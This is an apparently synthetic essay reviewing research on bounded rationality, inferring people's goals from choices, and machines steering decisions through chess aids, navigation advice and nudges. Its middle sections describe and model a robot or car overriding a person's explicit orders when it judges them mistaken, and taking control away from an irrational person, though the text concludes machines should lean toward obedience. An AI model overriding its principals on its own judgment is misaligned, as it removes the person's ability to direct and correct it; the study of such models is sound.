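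Those games were fast throughout, and the positions had few pieces. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners (2020), in *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality*, studied more than 100,000 moves from professional tournaments in which each player had at least two hours. They compared the professionals with an engine of roughly human strength and used a much stronger engine to judge both. The professionals played worse relative to the weaker engine when they had less time left. In complex positions, their moves differed from the weaker engine's more often but were not systematically worse. This suggests only that complexity harmed the professionals no more than it harmed a machine of similar strength. The weaker engine can also go wrong in complex positions, so complexity may have harmed both.

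Anderson and colleagues found that players who thought longer about a move were more likely to blunder, even when compared with others in the same position. Professionals' faster moves were also better on average. Players move at once when they recognise the right move and keep searching when they are lost, so these results don't show that thinking causes errors. A long pause is a useful sign that someone may need help, but telling them to hurry would probably make their decision worse.

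### Trade-offs and dominated health plans

A chess player does not have to weigh a faster win against a prettier one. Someone choosing a phone plan does have to weigh one cost against another. Shubatt and Yang (2024), in *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity*, a paper they updated in October 2026, use three plans as an example:

- Plan X costs $11 a month plus $3.45 per gigabyte.
- Plan Y costs $10.95 a month plus $4.45 per gigabyte.
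- Plan Z costs $32 a month plus $1.60 per gigabyte.

X is plainly better than Y for almost everyone, since it costs five cents more a month but saves a dollar on every gigabyte. Comparing Y with Z takes more work, because Z is cheaper only for someone who uses more than about 7.4 gigabytes a month.

In their model, a comparison is easier when |v₁ − v₂|/d is larger, where v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two options and d measures how much the options differ. For a person who uses five gigabytes, let d be the sum of the differences in the monthly fee and in the data charge. X beats Y by $4.95 and d is $5.05, so the ratio is 0.98. Y beats Z by more, $6.80, but d is $35.30, so the ratio is only 0.19. The person is therefore more likely to get the second comparison wrong, even though that mistake would cost more.

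Shubatt and Yang tested measures of trade-off difficulty on choices between goods, between gambles and between delayed payments. When people faced the same problem again, they were 15 percentage points more likely to change their answer if the problem involved the most difficult trade-offs than if it involved the least difficult.

Data that pool many people's choices are harder to interpret. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (Si, 2026) discusses an experiment in which people chose KitKat over M&M's 84 percent of the time and M&M's over fruit snacks 58 percent of the time. If everyone had the same tastes, KitKat should have beaten fruit snacks more than 84 percent of the time, but it won only 61 percent of the time. Si shows that a mixture of chocolate lovers and fruit lovers, none of them confused, could produce these figures, so a researcher who concluded from them that chocolate and fruit are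 hard to compare could be wrong. This objection is weaker against Shubatt and Yang's result, because they compared each person's answers with that person's earlier ones. It is a serious problem for a machine that learns from pooled data, because the machine could mistake an unusual taste for an error.

Differences in taste cannot justify choosing a dominated option, meaning one that is worse than another in some respect and better in none. Suppose two health plans are identical except that one costs $600 more a year and has a $500 lower deductible, the amount a patient pays before the insurer contributes. Anyone who chooses the more expensive plan will end the year at least $100 worse off, however sick or healthy they are.

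In *Choose to Lose*, Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor (2017) examined the choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm that offered many plans like this. Most chose a dominated plan, at an extra cost equal to 24 percent of its premium. Employees with low incomes were more likely to choose one, and most of those who chose one did not switch to a better plan the following year. In follow-up experiments with hypothetical choices, people chose badly mainly because they did not understand how the parts of a plan combine into a total cost, rather than because the menu was long. A shorter menu would therefore have helped less than showing employees what each plan would cost in a good year and a bad one.

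### Is caution about risk an error?

Most insurance is not dominated, meaning that no alternative leaves the buyer better off whatever happens. An employee who pays €300 to avoid a one in ten chance of losing €2,000 pays €100 more than the average loss, but gets rid of the risk. A machine that talks them out of the cover will make them worse off if they dislike risk enough to accept that price, but will help them if they misjudged a confusing offer. Economists disagree about how often such choices reflect a real preference.

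Much of the disagreement concerns prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979. According to the theory, people avoid risk when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely, and take risks when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely. Economists call this the fourfold pattern. The theory also includes loss aversion, which the ice-water experiment measured.

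In *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity*, Oprea (2024) tested whether these tendencies have much to do with risk. Participants valued sets of 100 boxes, for example 90 boxes containing $25 and 10 containing nothing. In the lottery version, they would receive the contents of one box picked at random. In the other version, which Oprea calls a mirror, they would receive the average of all the boxes, which is $22.50 for certain. Someone who dislikes risk might reasonably value the lottery at $18, but valuing the mirror at $18 is a mistake.

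Among the 184 participants in the main experiment, the fourfold pattern was 97 percent as strong in the mirrors as in the lotteries, and loss aversion was 80 percent as strong. People who showed these tendencies strongly in one version tended to show them strongly in the other (correlation 0.62). When 113 students did the task for five times the money, the figures fell to 82 and 54 percent. Oprea concluded that people largely use rough shortcuts when something is hard to value, and that policymakers should not treat the resulting choices as people's true preferences about risk.

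Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn, Robert Walatka and George Wu objected in 2025 that the experiment had confused its participants. Simonsohn described their analysis on Data Colada, a blog about research methods. Three quarters of the participants had made at least one error on questions about how the boxes paid. Among the rest, the median valuation of each mirror was about right, but valuations of the lotteries still showed the fourfold pattern. Of all participants, 21 percent gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 percent chance of $25 above a 90 percent chance of $25, compared with about 3 percent in earlier experiments.

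As in the experiments on stress, careless answers can look like an attitude to risk. Someone who names a random amount between $0 and $25 will average $12.50. That is $10 above the expected value of a 10 percent chance of $25 and $10 below that of a 90 percent chance, which matches the fourfold pattern. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, adds that such carelessness would also make valuations of lotteries and mirrors correlate.

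In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answers that the questions were meant to train people. Participants had to correct each wrong answer before moving on, and their error rate on the mirror questions fell by more than half by the end. Even among those who made no errors, the average valuation of the mirrors was wrong in the direction prospect theory describes, and mirror valuations still correlated strongly with lottery valuations. The median doesn't show this because many of these people valued the mirrors exactly right.

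That reply shows that confusion about the payment rule cannot explain everything. It does less to rule out carelessness, which also pushes answers toward prospect theory. Oprea regards low effort as one response to complexity, whereas the critics regard it as measurement error. A simpler test avoids some of this difficulty. If people choose between $2.50 for certain and a 10 percent chance of $25, random answers pull the result toward an even split and cannot create the fourfold pattern. Wu ran such an experiment, and Data Colada reports that people treated lotteries and mirrors quite differently.

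*Relating Risky to Riskless Preferences, and Their Joint Irrationality* (Wakker, 2025) accepts that riskless tasks can produce the pattern but denies that this counts against prospect theory. Kahneman and Tversky themselves considered the pattern irrational, and they derived it partly from the way people perceive things like brightness and temperature. Although Wakker and Oprea disagree about prospect theory, neither thinks an adviser should treat the pattern as what people really want. Wakker adds that prospect theory can help researchers remove these distortions from observed choices and estimate what people would want without them.

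Two papers from 2026 help separate caution from the fourfold pattern. In experiments by Bernheim and colleagues, people who understood the tasks remained cautious about small risks but showed much less of this apparent caution when there was no risk. Shubatt and Yang reversed part of the fourfold pattern by asking what chance of winning would make a gamble worth as much as a sure amount, rather than what sure amount is worth as much as a gamble. People then seemed to give small probabilities too little weight instead of too much. Caution can therefore be a real preference, but how it seems to vary with the odds depends partly on the question. A machine should not treat caution as an error just because it costs money on average, and should not measure it from a single set of answers.

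Some people may also dislike complexity itself. *A distance-based theory of lottery complexity* (2026) gives the value of a gamble as its expected utility minus λC, where C is how complex the gamble seems and λ is how much the person minds complexity. If λ is positive, the person will give up some expected gain for a simpler option. In this theory, that dislike is part of the person's preferences. If a machine's explanation makes the gamble seem simpler, C falls, and the person may change their mind even though their preferences have not changed.

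Doing the arithmetic for people may not be enough. In earlier experiments that Oprea cites, telling people the average payout of a gamble barely changed how they valued it. Oprea's own results also changed little with four boxes instead of 100. People might respond this way because they have a settled dislike of risk or because, as Oprea suggests, they find it hard to work out how much a risk matters to them, which a machine cannot calculate from the odds.

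## How could a machine know which action is best for a person?

A chess engine can recommend a move without any information about the player, because players nearly always want to win. Designers of automatic brakes can likewise assume that drivers do not want to hit the car in front. These assumptions occasionally fail, as when a parent tries to lose to a child, but they are safe enough to build into a machine.

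Choosing an energy tariff can be almost as simple. In some markets, competing suppliers sell identical energy under different tariffs, and customers often miss the cheapest one when the tariffs are complicated. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, doubt many claims about what people really want, but accept that these customers would rather pay less for the same energy. A machine that knows how much energy a household uses can calculate which tariff is cheapest for it.

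More often, the machine has to work out the goal from what a person says and does, some of which may be mistaken. Suppose a driver orders a self-driving car to take route A, which is three minutes slower on average than route B. The driver may have overlooked B, or may have chosen A because its travel time is more predictable and they have a court hearing to reach. Switching to B would help in the first case but could make the driver late in the second.

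### Inferring a goal from orders

A self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but it should not let a child accidentally switch it to manual control. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) starts from this contrast and builds a mathematical model of when a machine should follow orders. In the model, a person repeatedly gives a robot orders, and the robot either obeys or does something else. The robot's only aim is to serve the person's goal, which it has to learn from the orders. The person knows the goal but sometimes gives the wrong order.

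The value of an action a in situation s is θ·φ(s, a). Here φ lists the action's features, such as its average travel time and the chance of arriving late, and θ is a list of weights that measure how much the person cares about each feature. The robot can observe the features but not the weights. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of estimating such weights from behaviour.

To learn from faulty orders, the robot must assume something about how people make mistakes. Milli and colleagues assume that the probability of ordering an action is proportional to e^(Q/β), where Q is the action's value to the person and β is the noise level. The person almost always orders the best action when β is close to zero, and orders almost at random when β is very high. In between, the person makes small mistakes, which lose little value, more often than large ones. The ice-water experiment on gambling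 used the same formula, with the consistency measure μ equal to 1/β.

Milli and colleagues compare a blindly obedient robot with an ideal one. The ideal robot uses all the orders so far to update its probabilities for the possible goals, then takes the action with the highest expected value. They call its average gain over obedience the autonomy advantage:

Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

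They prove that Δ is never negative, because the ideal robot can always choose to obey and so departs from an order only when it expects to do better. They also prove that the ideal robot obeys every order only if the person is perfectly rational. If the person makes mistakes, the robot will eventually learn enough to recognise some of them, although it may obey many orders before then.

The average in this result covers all the goals the robot considers possible, weighted by their probabilities. A particular person can still do worse than with an obedient robot, and the guarantee fails if the probabilities are wrong. The ideal robot can eventually add more value for people who make more mistakes, but it learns their goals more slowly because their orders contain less information.

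### When the machine should ignore an order

Suppose a car is 80 percent sure that its driver prefers route A to route B by one unit of value. It gives the other 20 percent to the opposite possibility, that the driver prefers B by one unit. At a noise level of 1, a driver who prefers A will order B with probability 1/(1 + e), or about 27 percent, and a driver who prefers B will order it about 73 percent of the time. The driver orders B, and the car updates its probability that the driver prefers A:

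(0.8 × 0.27) / (0.8 × 0.27 + 0.2 × 0.73) ≈ 0.60

A is still more likely to be what the driver wants, so the car overrides the order. If the car had initially given A a probability of 60 percent instead of 80, the same order would have lowered it to 36 percent, and the car would have obeyed. The driver is equally prone to error in both cases, and only the car's earlier information differs.

If the car starts with an 80 percent probability that A is the right route, it will take A after a single order, whichever route the driver asks for. It will be right 80 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for an obedient car. A second order for B would lower the probability of A to 35 percent, and the car would take B. But that calculation treats the two orders as independent. If the driver asks for B twice because of one false belief about the traffic, the second order adds no new evidence,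 yet the car will count it anyway.

The result also depends heavily on the noise level. If the driver's true noise level is 0.5, they order the wrong route only 12 percent of the time. A car set to that level would obey the first order for B and be right 88 percent of the time, while a car set to a noise level of 1 would override the order and be right only 80 percent of the time. If a car detects damp hands and raises its estimate from 0.5 to 1, it will therefore start to overrule orders it would previously have followed, even if the driver is choosing as well as ever. The ice-water experiment gives little support for such an adjustment, since stress left people's average consistency almost unchanged.

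### What a wrong model leaves out

Milli and colleagues suggest a simpler robot that is less sensitive to this error. It ignores its starting probabilities and picks the weights that would make the person's orders most likely, a method called maximum likelihood. In the example, an order for B is more likely to come from someone who prefers B, so this robot obeys. A wrong estimate of the noise level does not change its actions. They also prove that it obeys a person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on an estimate of the person's goal would. However, the robot also discards prior knowledge that is accurate. If the car's 80 percent was well founded, obeying the first order lowers its success rate from 80 to 73 percent.

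Leaving out something that the person cares about can do more damage. Suppose the car's model contains only average travel time, and the car is built to prefer shorter times. The driver bound for court orders route A. B scores better however much weight average travel time gets, so the car treats the order as a mistake and takes B. Repeating the order will not help, because the car cannot learn a goal that its model does not contain. The driver will be late whenever B jams, whereas an obedient car would always have arrived on time.

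Milli and colleagues found the same problem in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models lacked some of these features disobeyed too often, and could do worse than blindly obedient robots. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but eventually gained the full advantage over blindly obedient ones. Designers who are unsure whether people care about a feature should therefore include it.

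A robot can also check its model for gaps. In one version, the robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it calculates whether it would have chosen the same action if it had learned about the person from that order alone. With a good model, the two actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model probably lacks an important feature, and the robot continues to obey. In the simulations, this robot outperformed the plain maximum-likelihood one when features were missing and did as well when none were.

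The researchers conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err toward obedience for now because their models of human preferences will almost certainly be wrong somewhere. The example of the hearing suggests another reason to err toward obedience, which is that a machine with a gap in its model can repeat the same error even when the person objects every time, whereas obeying can do no worse than the person's own mistakes.

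However, extra features can lead a machine to classify a mistake as a preference. A machine that models only total cost will correctly classify the choice of a dominated health plan as a mistake. If its designers add the deductible as something people might value in itself, the machine can attribute the same choice to a taste for low deductibles, even if the person misunderstood the plan.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

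Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how general this problem is. They describe a person using a reward function, R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, p, which represents everything that turns those wants into behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is then π = p(R). A machine can observe π, but it needs to know R.

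A machine could not work out R from a person's behaviour alone, even if it knew what they would do in every possible situation. Any behaviour is compatible with any goal, given a suitable planner, meaning a way of turning goals into actions. A driver who takes route A to court may want to be punctual and choose well, want to be late and consistently choose badly, or want nothing and follow a fixed routine. By the same reasoning, Ding Liren may have intended his king blunder on move forty of the seventh game in Singapore.

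These explanations are absurd, but more observation cannot rule them out, because each fits everything the person will ever do. The machine also cannot guarantee a small loss by acting cautiously. An earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues implies that, whatever the machine does, its loss under some possible goal would be at least half the worst possible loss.

The rival explanations are sometimes plausible. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice and Bob playing poker. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens. This is unlikely, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she has probably judged Bob's hand by the odds and expects to win. If she wants to flatter Bob by letting him win, she has probably judged it by his confidence and expects to lose. These goals are opposites, but her reasoning is sensible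 either way. Seeing how she reached her decision might reveal her goal, but only to an observer who already knew how to interpret her thoughts.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and goal pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it cannot be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The absurd pairs are hardly more complex than that description. One consists of the description plus a short instruction that the person wants to do exactly those things.

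A believable account needs much more detail than an absurd one. For example, thinking about an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, a bias called anchoring. A believable account would have to include how strong this effect is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A preference for simplicity therefore favours the absurd accounts. It also fails to distinguish a believable account from one in which the person has the opposite goal and the opposite way of pursuing it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, given a reasonable programming language. They argue that believable accounts are more complex, but do not prove it.

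Yet people infer one another's goals every day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these assumptions normative because they include a view of what counts as rational, and they hope that a few will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. The noise formula is one such assumption. It makes good actions more likely than bad ones, which rules out the driver who wants to be late and always fails. But it also assumes that errors are random, and many human errors are systematic. If a person makes the same mistake every day, a machine that relies on the formula will eventually infer that the person prefers it.

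Researchers have tried to keep the formula but relax it. Owain Evans and his colleagues built models that estimate a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning. Armstrong and Mindermann describe another approach, which starts with the noise formula and then adjusts the planner to fit someone who makes systematic mistakes. These methods can work well if their assumptions are roughly right, but researchers cannot confirm the assumptions from the person's behaviour alone.

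People also disagree about the assumptions. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. So when a machine classifies a choice as a mistake rather than a preference, it relies partly on a standard its designers chose.

Finding the right goal would not remove every difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot that served an irrational person's preferences as well as possible would take control away from that person, which they call the darker side of the argument against blind obedience. By their own model, this would be an improvement, because the model leaves out any value that people place on deciding for themselves, a "missing feature" in the terms used by Milli and colleagues.

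### Testing for improvable choices

Economists have developed tests for signs of a poor choice that don't require working out all the person's goals first. Bernheim and colleagues compared three of them in experiments with more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. One checks whether people understand their options, and another measures how confident they are in their choice. The third, which Oprea used in the experiment with boxes of money, checks whether people make the same pattern of choices in a similar task that has a right answer.

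In the main experiment, 999 people made 20 choices each. A typical choice was between $14 for certain and a 50 percent chance of $30. The sure amount was always one dollar above or below the gamble's average payout, so someone who cared only about the average would take it half the time. Participants took it about three quarters of the time. In the riskless version, they chose between $14 and the result of a calculation, such as 0.5 × $30. The three tests produced conflicting results on whether the extra caution was a mistake.

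| Test | How often people took the sure amount | What the test implies |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 75% if they described the options correctly, 67% if they did not | Caution is not a mistake |
| Confidence | 43% if their confidence was below 50 out of 100, 78% otherwise | Too little caution is a mistake |
| Matching pattern | 64% even without risk, when it was the larger amount only half the time | Caution is a mistake |

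To find out what low confidence meant, Bernheim and colleagues asked another 600 people to explain the choices they felt least sure about by rating eight possible reasons. Four of the reasons implied that the participants might have chosen badly, such as having misunderstood the options or used an unreliable shortcut. The other four, such as finding the two options almost equally good, did not.

For the gambles, a top-rated reason implied a bad choice in only 22 percent of cases. In 50 percent, a top-rated reason was that the chosen option was risky. When the question about confidence was more precise, the 22 percent rose to 38 percent. For the riskless sums, a top-rated reason implied a bad choice in 52 percent of cases. The same expression of doubt can therefore mean different things in different kinds of decision. A car that treated hesitation as a sign of error would often interrupt drivers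 who knew that route B might jam and had accepted the risk.

The matching test had a different weakness, because many people mistook the riskless sums for gambles. They took the "sure" amount 71 percent of the time, while the others took it 53 percent of the time, close to the correct 50 percent. Most of the matching pattern therefore came from this confusion, so it is weak evidence about whether caution toward real gambles is a mistake.

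Some people also seemed to distrust their own arithmetic. In another experiment, participants calculated the riskless amounts correctly more than 90 percent of the time, but in 9 percent of cases they chose the option that was worth less by their own calculation. When the second option was worth more, they chose it 93 percent of the time if only the first option required a sum, but 84 percent if only the second did. A machine could help by confirming the sum, without information about the person's attitude to risk.

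Checking people's understanding was the most dependable of the three tests, though it also missed many errors. Among people who described the riskless options correctly, 97 percent chose the larger amount, compared with 65 percent of those who did not. Still, a quarter of the wrong choices came from people who described the options correctly. Bernheim and colleagues expect the test to miss even more errors in choices that involve risk. An investigator also has to decide which facts to ask about, because the facts that matter differ between people. Someone who never thinks about a gamble's average payout may not know it, but may still understand everything that matters to them.

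If a choice fails a test of this kind, an observer has a reason not to treat it as evidence of what the person wants, but a choice that passes may still be a bad one. Bernheim and colleagues consider false alarms worse than missed errors, partly because a false alarm could lead someone to overrule a choice that was right for the person. Before suggesting a different route, a cautious machine could ask drivers how often they think B jams. If their answer is wrong, it could give them the correct figure and let them choose again.

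### Is there a true preference to find?

These tests and models assume that the person has a stable set of goals, which mistakes partly hide. Infante and colleagues question that assumption in their criticism of preference purification, a practice in which economists treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning. They argue that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. They also argue that psychology gives little reason to believe in such an agent, and that rational behaviour needs a psychological explanation as much as irrational behaviour does.

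In one of their examples, some students could choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money, while others received the mug first and could then sell it for the same sums. The median value of the mug was $3.12 for the first group and $7.12 for the second. Owning a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, so the figures are inconsistent, but the experiment doesn't show which one is wrong. In another example, workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. They picked unhealthy snacks more often if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungry, even if the delivery time was the same. Better reasoning might make a worker's choices consistent, but it would not determine whether the worker should choose the apple or the chocolate bar.

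Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised the idea of the nudge, define a bad decision as one that a person would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this definition to Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter. They ask why someone with Joe's tastes but none of his limitations would stop caring about the position of the food. Joe may see his choice as one between cake at the front and fruit at the back. Treating cake at the front and cake at the back as the same option requires a further judgment that logic alone does not supply.

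The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends a form of purification, thinks sound reasoning can identify some factors as irrelevant. Infante and colleagues concede their argument about Joe has less force against this view. But they point out that Hausman does not claim that sound reasoning can rank every pair of options. When it cannot rank two options, choosing differently depending on how they are presented is not necessarily a mistake.

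Hausman (2016) replied in *On the Econ within*, questioning three of their criticisms: that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for claims about them, and that policy should make it easier for people to choose instead of satisfying those preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) responded briefly in *‘On the Econ within’*, clarifying their account of the economists they were criticising and acknowledging that Hausman did not fully endorse that approach.

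Defenders of purification have a good case when a person's own aims conflict. If someone wants to stay healthy, knows that sugar binges are bad for her and regrets each one, an observer can conclude that the binges are mistakes by her own standards without imagining a second, perfectly rational person inside her. More generally, one could define a person's true preferences as those they would have if their aims and choices were changed just enough to be consistent.

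This works for the sugar binges, because giving them up would bring her choices into line with her other aims. It works less well for the mug, because someone who would value it at $3.12 in one situation and $7.12 in the other could become consistent by raising the lower figure, lowering the higher one or settling in between. None of these is obviously the smallest change.

The robot in Milli and colleagues' model cannot represent this kind of case, because the model assumes each person has one fixed set of weights. If the robot observed someone making both kinds of choice about the mug, it would probably estimate a value between the two and treat the differences as noise. More data would narrow its estimate around a value the person might never have held. The person may not settle on a value for the mug until they have to choose, and a machine that presents the choice will influence that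 value.

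## How can a machine steer a person, and do decisions improve?

Researchers who test steering usually avoid the problem of hidden goals by using games. Chess players want to win, and people paid by the point want points, so an experimenter can measure whether help improves their choices. The results show what steering can do when the machine has the right goal. A navigation system that has no information about the driver's court hearing is less able to help.

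### Warnings and recommendations

The two lightest forms of steering are the attention signal, which only warns a person, and the action signal, which recommends what to do. *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, 2025) compared them with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including amateurs and 36 players with master titles. In some games, a program showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged such moments without suggesting a move, and in the rest it gave no help.

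Action signals improved the immediate move more than attention signals did, because the player only had to copy the answer. But once players were on their own again after an action signal, they made more mistakes and took longer to decide. The researchers call this the "uncharted waters" effect. After an attention signal, players slowed down, thought harder and also played better on the moves that followed. Players still did better with either signal than with none, so the after-effect reduced the benefit of action signals without cancelling it.

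For expert players, attention signals gave more than 70 percent of the benefit of action signals. Weaker players gained less from attention signals. An attention signal warns that there is something to find on the board, which helps only if the player can find it.

A warning also helps only if there is time to examine the situation. When Ding Liren had seven seconds left for his fortieth move, he could have used an arrow pointing to the right knight move, but a lamp signalling that the moment was critical would have added little. Poulidis and colleagues likewise recommend action signals when speed matters more than reflection, as with a cockpit alert that shows a pilot how to avoid a mid-air collision. They prefer a warning for a manager whose sales figures have suddenly dropped, because the manager has time to investigate and may have information that the machine lacks.

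A warning can also point to part of the problem without giving the answer. *Explain Your Move* (2019) describes an experiment in which forty fairly strong chess players tried to solve fifteen puzzles, some of them with highlights on the pieces that supposedly mattered most. Three methods produced the highlights. The players did best with a new method designed to pick out only the pieces relevant to a particular move. One older method often confused them because it highlighted several pieces irrelevant to the solution. The other highlighted few pieces and was only marginally better than no highlights.

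Bad recommendations can do more harm than bad highlights, because people tend to follow them. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), people chose between two virtual index funds, one dominated by the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of good choices by more than 20 percentage points, while one that promoted the worse fund lowered it by almost 30. The chatbot was just as influential when the researchers presented it as a bank's and disclosed the bank's interest in the sale. Human advisers who were paid to promote a fund also swayed people, but significantly less.

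A chatbot could therefore have helped the American employees who chose dominated health plans, but an insurer could have used the same chatbot to sell them those plans. The effect size measures how strongly a recommendation influences people's choices, but not whether those choices improve.

### Advice for someone who will make mistakes later

Poulidis and colleagues attribute the uncharted waters effect to the advice interrupting players' train of thought and reducing their effort, which left them unprepared for the next move. The recommended move itself may also contribute. A chess engine picks the move that is best if perfect play follows, so it can lead a club player into a position that only a grandmaster could handle.

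The same thing can happen on the road. Suppose a navigation system knows two detours around a traffic jam. The first saves 10 minutes if the driver spots an unmarked turning, and nothing otherwise. The driver spots such turnings half the time, so it saves 10 × 0.5 = 5 minutes on average. The second saves only 7 minutes, but the driver follows it correctly nine times in ten, so it saves 7 × 0.9 = 6.3 minutes on average. The system should recommend the second detour to this driver, although a perfect driver would save more time with the first. It should recommend the first to anyone who spots more than 63 percent of unmarked turnings.

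Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, turn this into a general rule. Let Q(s, a) be the expected result if the person takes action a in situation s and then carries on at their usual standard. Let V(s) be the expected result if the person gets no help at all. The benefit of a recommendation is then:

Δ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

If the driver would save 4 minutes on average without advice, the 7-minute detour has a benefit of 2.3 minutes and the 10-minute detour has a benefit of 1 minute. When the machine can intervene only once, the best recommendation is the action with the highest Q, and the best moment to give it is the one with the highest Δ.

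The researchers estimated Q for chess players by training a neural network on 256 million positions from Lichess games. Given a position and a rating, the network predicts what players of that rating will do and how the game will end. Their system recommends the move with the best predicted result for a player of that rating. They compared its moves with those of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines, at 100,000 positions for each of five ratings, and used their model of human play to finish the games.

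At every rating, the moves chosen for a fallible player led to more wins than Stockfish's moves or the moves people actually played. The advantage over Stockfish was a little over 2 percentage points for players rated 800, who are beginners or casual players, and about 0.3 points for players rated 2,400, who are close to master strength or above it. These gains are small partly because a single move in a randomly chosen position seldom decides a game. The smaller advantage for stronger players fits the theory, since a player who makes few mistakes gains little from advice that allows for them.

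More frequent help changes which advice is best. If the navigation system will also announce the unmarked turning, the driver will nearly always find it, and the 10-minute detour becomes the better choice. The same reversal occurred in simulated full games. Moves chosen for a fallible player remained better than Stockfish's for players rated 800 even when the system chose up to half of their moves, but for players rated 2,400 only when it chose up to about one move in twenty.

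A machine that can help only once must also decide when to do so without knowing what opportunities will follow. Suppose it could now add 4 percentage points to a player's chance of winning. If it waits, there is an even chance of a later position where help would add 10 points, and otherwise it won't get another opportunity. Waiting would add 5 points on average, so the machine should wait. Narayanan and colleagues did not solve this problem in general. In the full games, their system intervened whenever the predicted benefit exceeded a threshold. In a preliminary analysis, the most useful moments to help weaker players often came when the opponent's king was exposed, perhaps because these players needed help to finish an attack.

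Twenty players from local chess clubs then tested the idea in 600 games. Each game started just after one of three moves: the new system's recommendation, Stockfish's choice or a typical human move. The participant played on without help against a program that imitated a player of similar strength.

Participants rated below 2,000 won significantly more often after the new system's moves than after either alternative. In the weakest group, the gap was more than 35 percentage points. Among players rated above 2,000, the system did no better than Stockfish, although its model had predicted an advantage of at least 20 percentage points for every group. The researchers note that models of human play are hardest to build for strong players.

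The 35-point gap greatly exaggerates what a player could expect in ordinary games, because the researchers chose positions where they predicted a large difference. The 2-point advantage in the simulations is a better guide, though it depends on a model of human play. The participants also could not reject the advice, because the recommended move was already on the board. A real adviser has to allow for people who follow one recommendation and ignore the next, which can be worse than following neither if both are part of the same plan.

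The experiment helps explain the uncharted waters effect. Nobody interrupted these players mid-game, so a broken train of thought cannot explain why the weaker ones did worse after Stockfish's moves; the choice of move alone was enough. This suggests two remedies. A machine can recommend actions that the person is able to follow up, or it can warn the person and let them find an action they understand.

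### Calculating a nudge

Designers of nudges often have to guess which presentation will help and then test it. *Optimal nudging* (Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths, 2020) proposes calculating the best presentation instead. Its model assumes that people look for information as long as they expect it to be worth the effort, which is a version of Simon's bounded rationality. A nudge makes some information easier to find than other information. A computer can try many presentations on a simulated person and select the one with the best result after subtracting the effort of looking.

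*Optimal nudging for cognitively bounded agents* (2023) tested the method more fully, using a game in which people choose one of several baskets of prizes. The screen shows how many points each type of prize is worth, but hides how many of each type a basket contains. A player can uncover one of these hidden numbers at a time, usually for a fee of 2 points, which stands for the effort of finding things out.

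In one version, the five types of prize are worth 1, 3, 8, 17 and 1 points. The hidden numbers run from 0 to 10 and average five, so an unexamined basket is worth 150 points on average. A player who finds nine of the 17-point prizes in a basket should raise that estimate to 17 × 9 + 13 × 5 = 218. Finding nine of a one-point prize would raise it only to 154. A sensible player therefore starts with the 17-point prizes and stops when revealing another number is unlikely to gain more than the fee.

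The main test gave everyone six numbers at the start, in a game with five baskets and five types of prize. In one condition, the computer chose all six at random. In the other two, three were random and the rest were either the most extreme values or the ones that would help the model person most. After paying their fees, participants averaged 162.7 points with random numbers, 169.8 with extreme ones and 174.5 with the calculated selection. These figures come from *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025), which compared the human players with AI models and reports that choosing at random earns 150 points and perfect play 183.6.

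The calculated selection thus did better than the obvious idea of showing people the most striking facts. The same game also allowed a comparison with more familiar nudges:

| Nudge | Average points without it | Average points with it |
|---|---|---|
| Offering one basket as the default | 160.9 | 174.9 |
| Suggesting a basket at the start | 171.0 | 172.1 |
| Suggesting another basket after the player has chosen | 171.0 | 171.1 |
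| Making one type of prize cheaper to check | 169.2 | 178.8 |

The suggestions barely changed players' points. The default had a large effect because players took it often. They ended up with the default basket 88 percent of the time when the game offered it as the default, compared with 51 percent when it did not. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. That is a good choice when the prizes have similar values, but a poor one when one type is worth far more than the rest.

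Players accepted the default about as readily when it was not the best basket as when it was, so the gain came from the default usually being good. By contrast, when the nudge lowered the fee for checking one type of prize, players were less likely to start with that type if it was not worth checking. Part of the gain from this nudge came from the fee reduction itself, from 3 points to 1.

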